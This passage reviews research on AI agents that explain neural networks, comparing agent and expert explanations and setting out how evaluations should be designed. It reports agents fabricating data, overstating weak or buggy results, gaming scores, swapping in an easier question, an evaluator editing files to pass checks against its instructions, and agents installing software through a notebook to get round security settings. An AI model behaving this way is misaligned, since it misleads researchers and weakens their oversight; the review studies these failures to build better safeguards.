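| | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were the best by a small margin on the benchmark, but by far the worst on this circuit. According to Khan and colleagues, Gemini often treated signals from the logit lens or a component's position as causal evidence. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but a good score on small artificial networks evidently doesn't guarantee one on a real language model.

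Claude's work on one of the heads shows how revision can improve an explanation. The head attends mostly to the third number, so HYVE proposed that it is a main route by which that number reaches the end. If so, removing the head should have lowered the model's accuracy, but it didn't. HYVE then proposed that the head is a backup, which matters only when two other heads that carry the third number are missing. When it removed all three, accuracy fell further than when it removed only the other two. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with those two heads removed and 12% with all three removed.

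The published literature already described backup heads, so a language model could have learned the idea in training. The agent recognised that this familiar idea explained an unexpected result, then designed the experiment that would confirm it. Much of experts' work consists of applying existing ideas in this way. Khan and colleagues chose a circuit published after the models' reported training data ended, so the models are less likely to have remembered the answer itself.

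### Agents that read attribution graphs

In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) built a multi-agent system that answers questions about a model by following connections through an attribution graph, which is much larger than the short list of components HYVE starts from. One question might be whether a prediction depends on spurious features, which are properties of the text unrelated to the right answer. The system needs no extra training. For each kind of task, researchers write instructions in ordinary language and supply tools, such as one that strengthens or weakens a feature inside the model.

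Tan and colleagues tested it on finding spurious features in probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations. They also tested it on finding the secret word in models trained for the guessing game used to test the activation oracles. On both tasks it did as well as or better than specialised methods that don't use the graph. These results show that an agent can extract useful information from an attribution graph without a person reading the graph first. However, an agent can name the secret word correctly and still be wrong about how the model stores it or avoids saying it.

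## Comparing a machine's explanation with an expert's

Most of the agents described so far were compared with other machines or scored against a known answer. To find out whether a machine could take an expert's place, researchers have to give both the same features or circuits and score their explanations in the same way. Few researchers have tried this. In one of the two studies that come closest, the experts scored lowest by a wide margin. In the other, the experts' published explanations were the answer key, so a machine could match the experts but not beat them. Neither result is good evidence about whether experts or machines explain networks better.

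### Twenty-seven features

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in a 2025 supervised research programme on AI alignment, began by looking for faults in the labels that Delphi writes in a single pass. They checked the labels for the first 50 features of one SAE, trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, against their own criteria. A label should cover most of what activates the feature, take no more than two short sentences, survive attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Delphi's labels failed for 19 of the 50 features (38%). Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described what activates a feature when its effect on the output would have explained it better. Three were unclear or wordy, including one of 89 words. Two were wrong, including a label about short substrings for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

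Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these faults. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write sentences to test a hypothesis, see which tokens a feature promotes, strengthen the feature while the model generated text, and score its own draft labels. Running it cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The cheapest run cost about 2,000 times as much as one of Paulo and colleagues' single-pass labels, though the two methods used different language models.

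Finally, human experts in mechanistic interpretability labelled features using Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting them, where they could try out prompts and strengthen or weaken a feature. These are the mean scores on the 27 features that all three methods labelled:

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
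| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The experts' labels scored 58% on detection, not far above guessing, when the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. Such a low score would be surprising for people who had tested their ideas on the network, and one of the features shows how it came about.

Delphi labelled this feature "The phrase 'so far'", and the label scored 97.5% on detection. An expert had found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label covered all three phrases, specified which word in each one activates the feature, and scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so a judge who applied both correctly would identify at least as many of the activating texts with the expert's label. The expert's label could do worse only on inactive texts that contain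 "thus far" or "to date", and few texts do. Nearly all of the 38.5-point difference must therefore come from the judge misapplying the longer label.

Other results also suggest that the judge contributed to the experts' lower scores. One expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection although it had held up when people tested it by hand. Reversing all the judge's answers would have given 69.5%, which suggests that the label did separate the texts and the judge applied it backwards. The experts were also slightly further behind Delphi on the features that are easiest to identify, even though an expert is unlikely to misidentify a feature that mostly responds to one word. They averaged 70.0% to Delphi's 89.5% on the five features for which a single token accounts for at least half of the activation, and 59.5% to Delphi's 76.2% on the five whose activation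 is spread over the most tokens.

The embedding score measures similarity in meaning numerically instead of asking a judge to apply the label. The experts were only 1.6 points behind on this score, but the three methods' scores are so close that the measure may be poor at distinguishing good labels from bad ones.

### What the scores rewarded

Detection and fuzzing measure only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. An expert described one feature as anticipating a next token related to applications, and this label scored 55%. Delphi's label, which described the preceding text, scored 85.5%. If the expert was right, describing the feature's effect helps somebody who wants to know what the feature does, but it doesn't raise the score and makes the label harder to use for predicting activity. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this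 kind.

The agent had a tool for finding such effects but rarely used it, because the results didn't raise its score. In one run it tested four theories about a feature in five rounds of experiments, then reworded its label 45 times trying for a 2% improvement. In several runs it found a correct explanation and replaced it with a worse one. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's, because labels like those scored well.

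They also wrote a simple script that tried several labelling strategies on each feature and kept the label with the highest score. The script beat both Delphi and the agent, but keeping the highest score would give it an advantage even if all the strategies were equally good. If the scores of five equally good labels varied at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would be about 6 points above their average, which is more than the difference between Delphi and the agent.

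Parkhamchuk and Payne take the experts' low scores as weak evidence that many SAE features have no short, accurate description, whoever writes it. But if the judge misapplied the experts' labels, the scores don't support this. The best scores from any method are better evidence. They averaged 91.6% for features concentrated on one token and 76.7% for the most spread-out ones, but a stronger judge might have done better with the same labels.

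The study doesn't show that the experts' labels were better, either. Parkhamchuk and Payne think they were, but the experts wrote them to meet criteria that the two researchers had chosen, and nobody compared the labels without knowing who had written them. The sample is also small and comes from one layer of one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and scored the automatic labels, so it may have applied labels in its own style more accurately.

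### Six published circuits

Tal Haklay, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), tested whether an agent could rediscover what experts had already published. They chose six circuits whose components researchers had sorted into classes by role:

| Task | Network | Components | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
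| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Tracking which box holds what | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and the list of components, and studied one component at a time. In each round it examined the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses, and requested new experiments with attention patterns, the logit lens or activation patching. Once it had described every component, Claude grouped the components by function, using only the descriptions and the evidence for them. The judge, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the roles in the published account. The agent scored a point if the experts had given the component the same role.

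For comparison, the researchers gave the same Claude model a fixed set of experimental results and had it describe each component in a single pass. Both systems came fairly close to the published accounts but did not consistently match them. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, yet did about as well as the single pass.

One reason may be that the scoring counts only whether a description matches a published role. The agent reported that one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small works for people's names but not for companies. If this is right, the agent had added to the published account, but the judge could only pick the published role that the description most resembled. Matching from a short list is also lenient. In the greater-than circuit, all the heads belong to one class and all the MLP layers to the other, so a description that only suggested the component's type could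 be scored as correct.

### What the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results or access to the web. It named all sixteen heads in five of the six classes by layer and number, including every name mover and S-inhibition head. Its only mistake in these classes was listing two other heads as duplicate token heads.

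This knowledge would have been easy to miss. Claude didn't say during the analysis that it recognised the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms. Its score wasn't perfect, even though it could recite most of the answers. A system may therefore have learned the published account in training even if it misses some of the answers and uses its own words.

A model can also guess an answer it hasn't memorised. Claude said it didn't know the circuit for tracking boxes, but from one example it sketched an algorithm broadly like the published one: link each object to its box, find the box named in the question, and copy the object. The known circuits perform simple tasks, which can be done in only a limited number of plausible ways.

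To test how far Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers corrupted the results on the indirect-object task. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The results are intact at α = 0 and worthless at α = 1. Both systems did much worse once α was above 0.7. Memory alone can't explain Claude's performance, because its instructions identified the head it was studying, so if it had been reciting the published roles, it would have done just as well with worthless results.

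Accuracy hardly fell at lower values of α. This could be a sign of memorisation, but the partly shuffled weights may also still have shown the pattern to a careful reader. Suppose that a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8, and "John" and "store" 0.1 each, and that the shuffle exchanges the weights of "Mary" and "John". At α = 0.6, "Mary" gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38 and "John" gets 0.52, so the wrong name has the highest weight. But each prompt has its own shuffle, so over ten prompts the weight on the correct name will stay fairly high while the errors fall on different words. The test also can't rule out that memory helped Claude interpret good evidence. A model that has memorised the six roles needs much less evidence to pick one than an expert needed to come up with it.

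### When the answer key is doubtful

Some disagreements between the agent and the experts may have come from errors in the experts' accounts. The published account calls one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This is far more often than chance would produce, so the published description has some basis. But an expert who had seen only this figure would probably have described the head more cautiously, and an agent that did the same might have been marked wrong.

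The account of the box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. It describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object, so they should attend to it. Haklay and colleagues measured this on 500 prompts and found that only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the prompts. One head did so in 90% of prompts and another in 2%. A role that is accurate for a group of heads can be wrong for many of its members, and the agent had to describe each head separately.

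### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore looked for a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they exchanged the QK matrices, and separately the OV matrices, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed over 40 prompts. The distance between two heads is

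½ (√JSD(QK) + √JSD(OV))

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average. A name mover and a negative name mover, for instance, attend to similar tokens, so exchanging their QK matrices should change little. Exchanging their OV matrices should matter much more, because one head promotes the name and the other suppresses it.

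The silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. If a is a head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and b its average distance from those in the nearest other group, the head scores

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75, and swapping the two distances gives −0.75. The grouping's score is the average over all its heads. This table compares the experts' groupings with those of the agent and the single pass, over 15 groupings by each system. It leaves out the greater-than circuit, whose heads all belong to one class.

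| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best | Single pass, mean | Single pass, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
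| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The experts' grouping beat the agent's average on all five circuits. It beat the single pass's average on four and tied on the fifth. The best machine grouping matched or beat the experts' grouping on four of the five circuits, but that comparison is unfair to the experts, because the researchers picked the best machine grouping after seeing the scores, while the experts had only one grouping per circuit. On the acronym circuit, the agent's scores had a mean of −0.02 and varied by about 0.17. If 15 independent scores varied at random by that much around that mean, the highest would be about 0.27 on average, close to the agent's best score of 0.30.

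Choosing the best grouping is still reasonable in practice, since the swap test needs no published answers. Haklay and colleagues compared the score with another standard by checking whether higher-scoring groupings also agreed more with the experts. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.74 for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 for the one in Pythia.

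Like a faithfulness score, the swap test doesn't evaluate the descriptions. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and it can supplement a test of the explanations but not replace one.

### Comparisons with newer models

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents built on newer, stronger models than Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a reversal of the usual task, each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and had to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write texts and see which features they activated. The evaluators compared its choice with a reference feature selected by experts, using three measures: how highly the feature ranks among all features on texts about the concept, how well its activation separates those texts from others, and how much more the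 model writes about the concept when the feature is strengthened.

| | Rank | Separation | Steering | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |

The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that are active on the right texts, but the features they chose had about half as much effect on what the model wrote as the experts' did. Some failures came from misreading results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote suitable test sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that was more active on the English sentence than on the Portuguese one. On another task, it noticed that a candidate for "cat" was also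 active on "copycat" and "catalytic converter", concluded that the feature was detecting the letters, and rejected it, as a careful expert would.

In 27 of its 60 searches, Claude Opus 5 tested the expert's feature but submitted a different one.

This benchmark favours the experts, however. The texts that the evaluators used for scoring had also served to check most of the expert features, whereas the agents never saw them. The rank score is also relative to the expert's choice:

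200 × r(expert) / (r(agent) + r(expert))

where r is the feature's average rank, so the expert scores 100 by definition. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly, as the expert's did, and scored 88.75 on steering to the expert's 85.00. But its average rank was about 643 and the expert's was 13, for a rank score of 200 × 13 / 656, or about 4. The agent's overall score was therefore 64 and the expert's 95, although either feature would have served somebody who wanted the model to write Portuguese. And since the benchmark supplies the concept, it tests whether an agent can find a feature that fits a hypothesis and leaves out the harder job of thinking of one.

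*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) compares machine and human groupings of features in 15 attribution graphs. Its pipeline uses GPT-5 mini to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. It succeeded 81% to 83% of the time for machine groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. The machine groups had an advantage because the pipeline had formed them from the same kind of description that the test used. When the language model instead had to pick out texts that activate the group's features, it succeeded about 82% of the time for both kinds of group.

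Even the second test leaves out part of the experts' work. It does not use the names people had given their groups, because a language model wrote the descriptions of those groups too. The pipeline also does not use the connections between features, which people often rely on when grouping them. Patel and colleagues found that, on arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

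Some recent systems that propose hypotheses have not been compared with experts on that task. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanist* that their system generates better hypotheses about mechanisms than Claude Code and an earlier AI scientist. Human experts judged the system's experiments but did not propose hypotheses for comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would use circuits or features that nobody has explained in print. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task for this reason. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), which studies reinforcement-learning agents, recommends two further precautions: asking the language model for the answer before showing it any evidence, and reporting how well it does without the method under test. Both would be easy to adopt for circuits. Researchers would also have to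 keep the answers private or replace the circuits regularly, because a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models.

Both sides also need the same tools, information and aim. On the 27 features, the agent could check its score as it worked, while the experts were writing for readers. In the study of published circuits, the agent examined each component separately, whereas the original researchers could use what they learned about one head to decide where to look next. Equal time is harder to define, because an agent can run hundreds of experiments in parallel and an hour of an expert's time costs more than many of the agent's runs. Reporting how good each side's explanations are after an hour, a day and a week, along with the cost, would be more informative.

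Comparing a machine's explanations with one expert's isn't enough, because experts disagree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends having several people write explanations independently, then measuring how well they agree with one another and with the machine. If two experts agree on only 70% of components, a machine that agrees with each of them on 70% matches them as closely as they match each other, which is the most this comparison can show.

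The judges shouldn't know who wrote an explanation, as in Khan and colleagues' study. When human and machine explanations are compared, hiding the names may not be enough, because Delphi's long lists of tokens are easy to recognise. An editor could first put every explanation into the same format, as long as the edits keep any qualifications. The judge must also be able to apply a qualified explanation, and researchers can check this in advance with explanations they know to be correct.

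Finally, the score should depend on predictions about results that neither side has seen. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about how a network works must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests showing people an explanation, having them predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation. The expert and the machine could also make the predictions themselves, so that nobody else has to interpret their wording.

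Suppose each author states the probability that a new text will activate the feature, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. For "To date, nobody has replied", the expert who knew about "to date" might say 90%, and an author who knew only about "so far" might say 5%. If the feature is active, the expert scores log₂ 0.9 = −0.15 and the other author scores log₂ 0.05 = −4.3. The extra detail that counted against the expert's label would now count in its favour.

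The predictions should also cover interventions. Predictions about activation can't settle whether OpenAI's full-stop neuron signals an upcoming capital letter or counts sentences. If it signals a capital letter, strengthening it in the middle of a sentence should make a capital letter more likely, but there is no reason to expect this if it counts sentences.

Somebody still has to choose the texts and interventions, and a test set without "to date" would not have distinguished the two labels for "so far". One solution would be for the expert and the machine to choose half of the tests each. An expert who suspects that the machine's label is too narrow could then include texts that would show this, and the machine could include texts that test the expert's label in the same way.

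## Dividing the work between researcher and machine

Researchers have to decide how much of their work to give to an agent before a fair comparison is available. Explaining part of a network involves six decisions: which question to ask, which units to study, which candidate explanations to consider, how to test them, how to run the tests, and whether to accept the result. A machine may handle some of these well and others badly, so it makes sense to consider each separately. Two studies of AI research in general suggest that agents do much better when every attempt is scored.

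### Research with and without a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Public benchmarks measure each kind. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and repeated this for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten kinds. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

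Chen and colleagues, who did this work with Anthropic, don't treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' score is the best of about 150 methods, so it is probably partly due to luck. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

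In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same Claude model the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the kind of data a model receives. An agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and access to GPUs for each question. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

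Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model can't account for the difference, but having a score to improve might. Chen's agents could try 150 methods and keep the best, so it didn't matter if most of them were poor. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no such score to improve. Their AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but a rejection doesn't show what to try instead, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither study tested this explanation, and the standards also differed. Chen's agents had to beat ideas that nobody had been allowed to revise, whereas the others had to match months of work by specialists.

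A score also has to measure the right thing, or agents will produce results like the feature labels in the previous section, which scored higher but were less accurate. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined them with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and none of it on another has an average of 40%, but a geometric mean of √(0.8 × 0) = 0. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Interpretability researchers could take the same precautions when scoring explanations.

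### Choosing the question and the units

A person should choose the question, because the choice depends on what the explanation is for, and no benchmark can determine that. Agents can still help to make a vague question specific. In Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), Bissell and colleagues describe giving their agent, Scribe, the genomics model Evo 2, an SAE and a bacterial genome, and asking it to find interesting features. Scribe found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, which human researchers had already described in a preprint. However, interesting features are easier to recognise in a genomics model than in most networks, because biologists have names for many parts of a genome.

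The error to look for is that the agent has replaced the original question with an easier one. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues was asked to design a detector. After its first attempts failed, it instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The researcher can make such changes visible by writing down the question, and what would count as an answer, before the agent starts.

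Machines are better suited to choosing which units to examine than to choosing the question, because they can try many units quickly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an agent looking for information about gender can find the most informative layers and token positions without human help. But somebody has to decide what kinds of unit to search, since a search over single neurons can miss a property that the network spreads across many. Repeating the search with another kind of unit, such as SAE features or whole layers, is a simple way to check for missed properties.

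### Proposing candidates

Agents can draw on knowledge of far more subjects than any one researcher. Goodfire gives the example of Evo 2 behaving differently on the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning researcher might see nothing special about these sequences, but a language model will recognise them as the three codons that tell a cell to stop building a protein. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

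However, the candidates that a machine proposes may all be of one kind. When Chen's agents proposed methods to make a model give in to users less, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers, following the best-known work on the subject. For power seeking, 95% came from one family of methods, which trains a model on preferences between answers. Chen and colleagues then accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. In an open-ended audit, the winning method did much better than before on power seeking but worse on giving in to users.

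A researcher who wants variety could therefore ask for candidates of different kinds, and write down a few of their own before reading the agent's list. Looking again after the first candidates fail is also worthwhile, since one of the reviewers said that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

### Designing the test

Barez gives an example of a test that distinguishes two candidate explanations in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda published at Oxford in January 2026. Suppose a neuron in a medical model activates on "patient age 72". It might detect age or risk factors. Testing additional elderly patients with many risk factors wouldn't show which, because they would activate the neuron in either case. The inputs that would help are a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly one with few.

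Once somebody has stated the candidates, a language model can write hundreds of such inputs. The researcher's main job is to check that the candidates predict different results and to rule out any that the architecture makes impossible. The researcher should also check that the plan includes an intervention, since Claude Code left out causal tests in about half of its runs on known circuits.

Another common fault is a test that is too weak. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 left. Both agents relied heavily on small, synthetic or handpicked data. If a small experiment would detect a real effect only 40% of the time, an agent that gives up after one negative result will discard a correct hypothesis 60% of the time. The plan should therefore include the smallest effect the experiment could reliably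 detect, as well as the result that would refute each candidate.

### Running the experiments

This is the easiest stage to delegate. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Goodfire's most useful step was to give its agents a notebook, a document that combines code, results and comments. An agent can load a large model once and, if a later step fails, fix and rerun only that step. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question. They often take different approaches, and Goodfire counts matching conclusions as replication. When all the agents use the same language model, this is weaker than replication by independent researchers, because the agents may share the model's mistakes.

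Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism, in three ways:

- **Taking shortcuts.** An agent that couldn't download a dataset made up data showing the trend it expected.
- **Presenting bad results as good ones.** An agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision and recall, and if half of the cases are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67.
- **Mistaking bugs for discoveries.** An agent accepted 100% accuracy at face value when an error in the code had produced it.

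Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly the opposite. Their agents gave up their most ambitious claims and reported negative results, and the final papers showed no sign of hidden or invented data. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. A researcher therefore needs to look for ideas that an agent abandoned too early as well as for false successes.

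Agents may also get around restrictions. When Goodfire's security settings stopped agents from installing software in the usual way, some installed it through the notebook.

### Accepting the result

Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent of the tests software developers run to check whether a program works, so an agent can't easily tell when an experiment is finished or when a result is too good to be true. The files it sees also lack much of the relevant background, such as ideas that colleagues have already tried and dropped. Goodfire uses other language models as critics, some during an experiment and some afterwards. In one case GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4, but Goodfire gives no figures for how often its critics are right. People still have to validate the results, and this has become the main bottleneck. Unlike unreadable software, unreviewed experiments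 don't stop researchers from continuing related work, as long as nobody relies on them.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, do give figures for a similar approach. They built an evaluator, MechEvalAgent, that examines the code and data of an interpretability project as well as its written report. It checks three things:

1. **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
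2. **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a new agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
3. **Generalisability:** whether the findings hold for another model or other data, and whether the method works on a related task.

They applied it to 30 projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten answering open questions, and people had written the other ten. 80% of the projects failed at least one coherence check, and 93% failed at least one reproducibility check. These figures make the projects look worse than they were, because a missing software package was enough to fail a check. Each evaluation also ran three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed every time. If a single run wrongly failed a sound project 10% of the time, at least one of three independent runs would fail it 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time.

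Some of the failures were serious. In a replication of the indirect-object work, an agent reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The score on the full dataset was higher, 0.72 instead of 0.66, so the omission didn't inflate the result, but a reader of the report could not have known that. The projects by people had faults too, such as a repository that lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

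Human reviewers used the same checklists and agreed with the evaluator on 89% of coherence checks, 81% of reproducibility checks and 81% of generalisability checks. When the evaluator was given only the written report, agreement on reproducibility fell to 26%. When it could read the code but not run it, agreement was 57%. In both cases it tended to mark too many projects as failing.

The human reviewers found 87 problems. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed, usually in less than the 2.2 hours a person needed on average. But it had three runs at each project, and each project had only one human reviewer. The three reviewers, who had also helped write the study, rated the evaluator's findings at 4.7 or more out of 5. People who hadn't built the system might have been stricter. Human readers are still useful, since they found 20 problems that the evaluator missed.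 In one case, a report presented a number as a neuron's average effect across several tasks, when it came from the translation task alone.

The evaluator also needs checking. In early tests it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to reveal any changes.

Generalisation is the hardest of the three to judge. The evaluator had up to three tries at finding a suitable model or dataset, and only 10% of the projects failed a check. Sometimes the evaluator tested only whether the early layers of another model had a similar function, which the human reviewers considered insufficient. If a finding held in half of all other models, an evaluator that had three tries and stopped at the first success would confirm it seven times out of eight.

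People also disagree about what to test. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan said reviewers may ask whether a method works on other tasks, whether a finding holds in other models, or whether a general idea carries over to similar settings. Path patching, the method used to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, can be used on other tasks, but the Pythia models have a different circuit. This doesn't make the explanation of GPT-2 wrong. Researchers can avoid some of the confusion by stating in advance which models and inputs an explanation should cover.

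In *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe an earlier version of their evaluator, in which an agent devised new situations to test what somebody had learned from a finding. They admit that it "often misses the point". They also don't know how to evaluate the evaluator. One partial solution would be to plant errors in sound projects and count how many the evaluator finds.

### Expert oversight or full automation

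Barez proposes keeping people involved throughout. In the main example, a doctor asks why a diagnostic model gave its answer. An agent forms explicit hypotheses about the model's internals, tests them, and explains the result in medical terms. The doctor can then ask for a correction. The doctor may know that a usual assumption about iron deficiency doesn't apply to this patient's group, which nobody could learn from the activations. The hypotheses must be explicit because a wrong one leads to a harmful correction. For example, if the neuron in the earlier example detects risk factors, removing it to reduce the influence of age would also damage the model's legitimate assessment of risk.

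Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts find errors and whether corrections based on them work. But a correction can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Removing the risk neuron, for example, might well reduce the influence of age, which would seem to confirm that the neuron detects age. Barez's plan includes tests for side effects, which could reveal the mistake. The experts in this plan know medicine rather than neural networks, so they could catch a medical error but probably not a badly designed patching experiment. The agenda has no results yet, and Barez lists the scarcity of experts and the cost of computation among its difficulties.

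Advocates of full automation cite speed and scale, as Casper did in 2023. Tan calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for agents, because they need only a model and computing power to run most experiments, and can test claims by intervening on the model. In Mechanist, the system by Wang and colleagues, separate agents handle hypotheses, experiments, verification and revision, and a shared memory records findings, open questions and unexplored directions. Other researchers would skip explicit hypotheses and train ever larger systems to translate activations into words. Barez calls this the "bitter lesson" approach and regards such systems as useful parts of the proposed pipeline. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that giving interpretability agents activation oracles, which are systems of this kind, has so far shown no clear benefit.

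Scale is a strong argument for automation, since checking a million feature labels at one minute each would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. But agents can make mistakes faster than anyone notices them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks could look convincing and still contain systematic errors, even if no agent intends to deceive. A second agent may miss these errors if it has the same blind spots.

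How much a person needs to check depends on how people will use the result. For a catalogue of a million labels, a random sample will do. If a careful reader finds no mistakes in 300 of them, the error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 wrong labels. That may be acceptable for a search tool, but if a company is relying on one of those labels to decide whether a model is safe to release, an expert should examine the evidence for that label directly.

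### What the record should contain

Such an examination is possible only if the agent has kept a record. Agents can log everything, and *MechEvalAgent* recommends keeping the detours that papers usually leave out, because they show whether an agent changed its hypotheses in response to evidence. Chen's agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training began, and could not change the description after seeing the result. For a machine-made explanation of a network, the record should contain:

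- the original question, any later changes to it, and the models and inputs that the explanation covers
- the units that the agent studied and any others that it tried
- every candidate explanation, including the rejected ones, with its source and the result that ruled it out
- what each candidate predicted, written down before the test
- every test, including failed and inconclusive ones, and the number of attempts behind any "best" score
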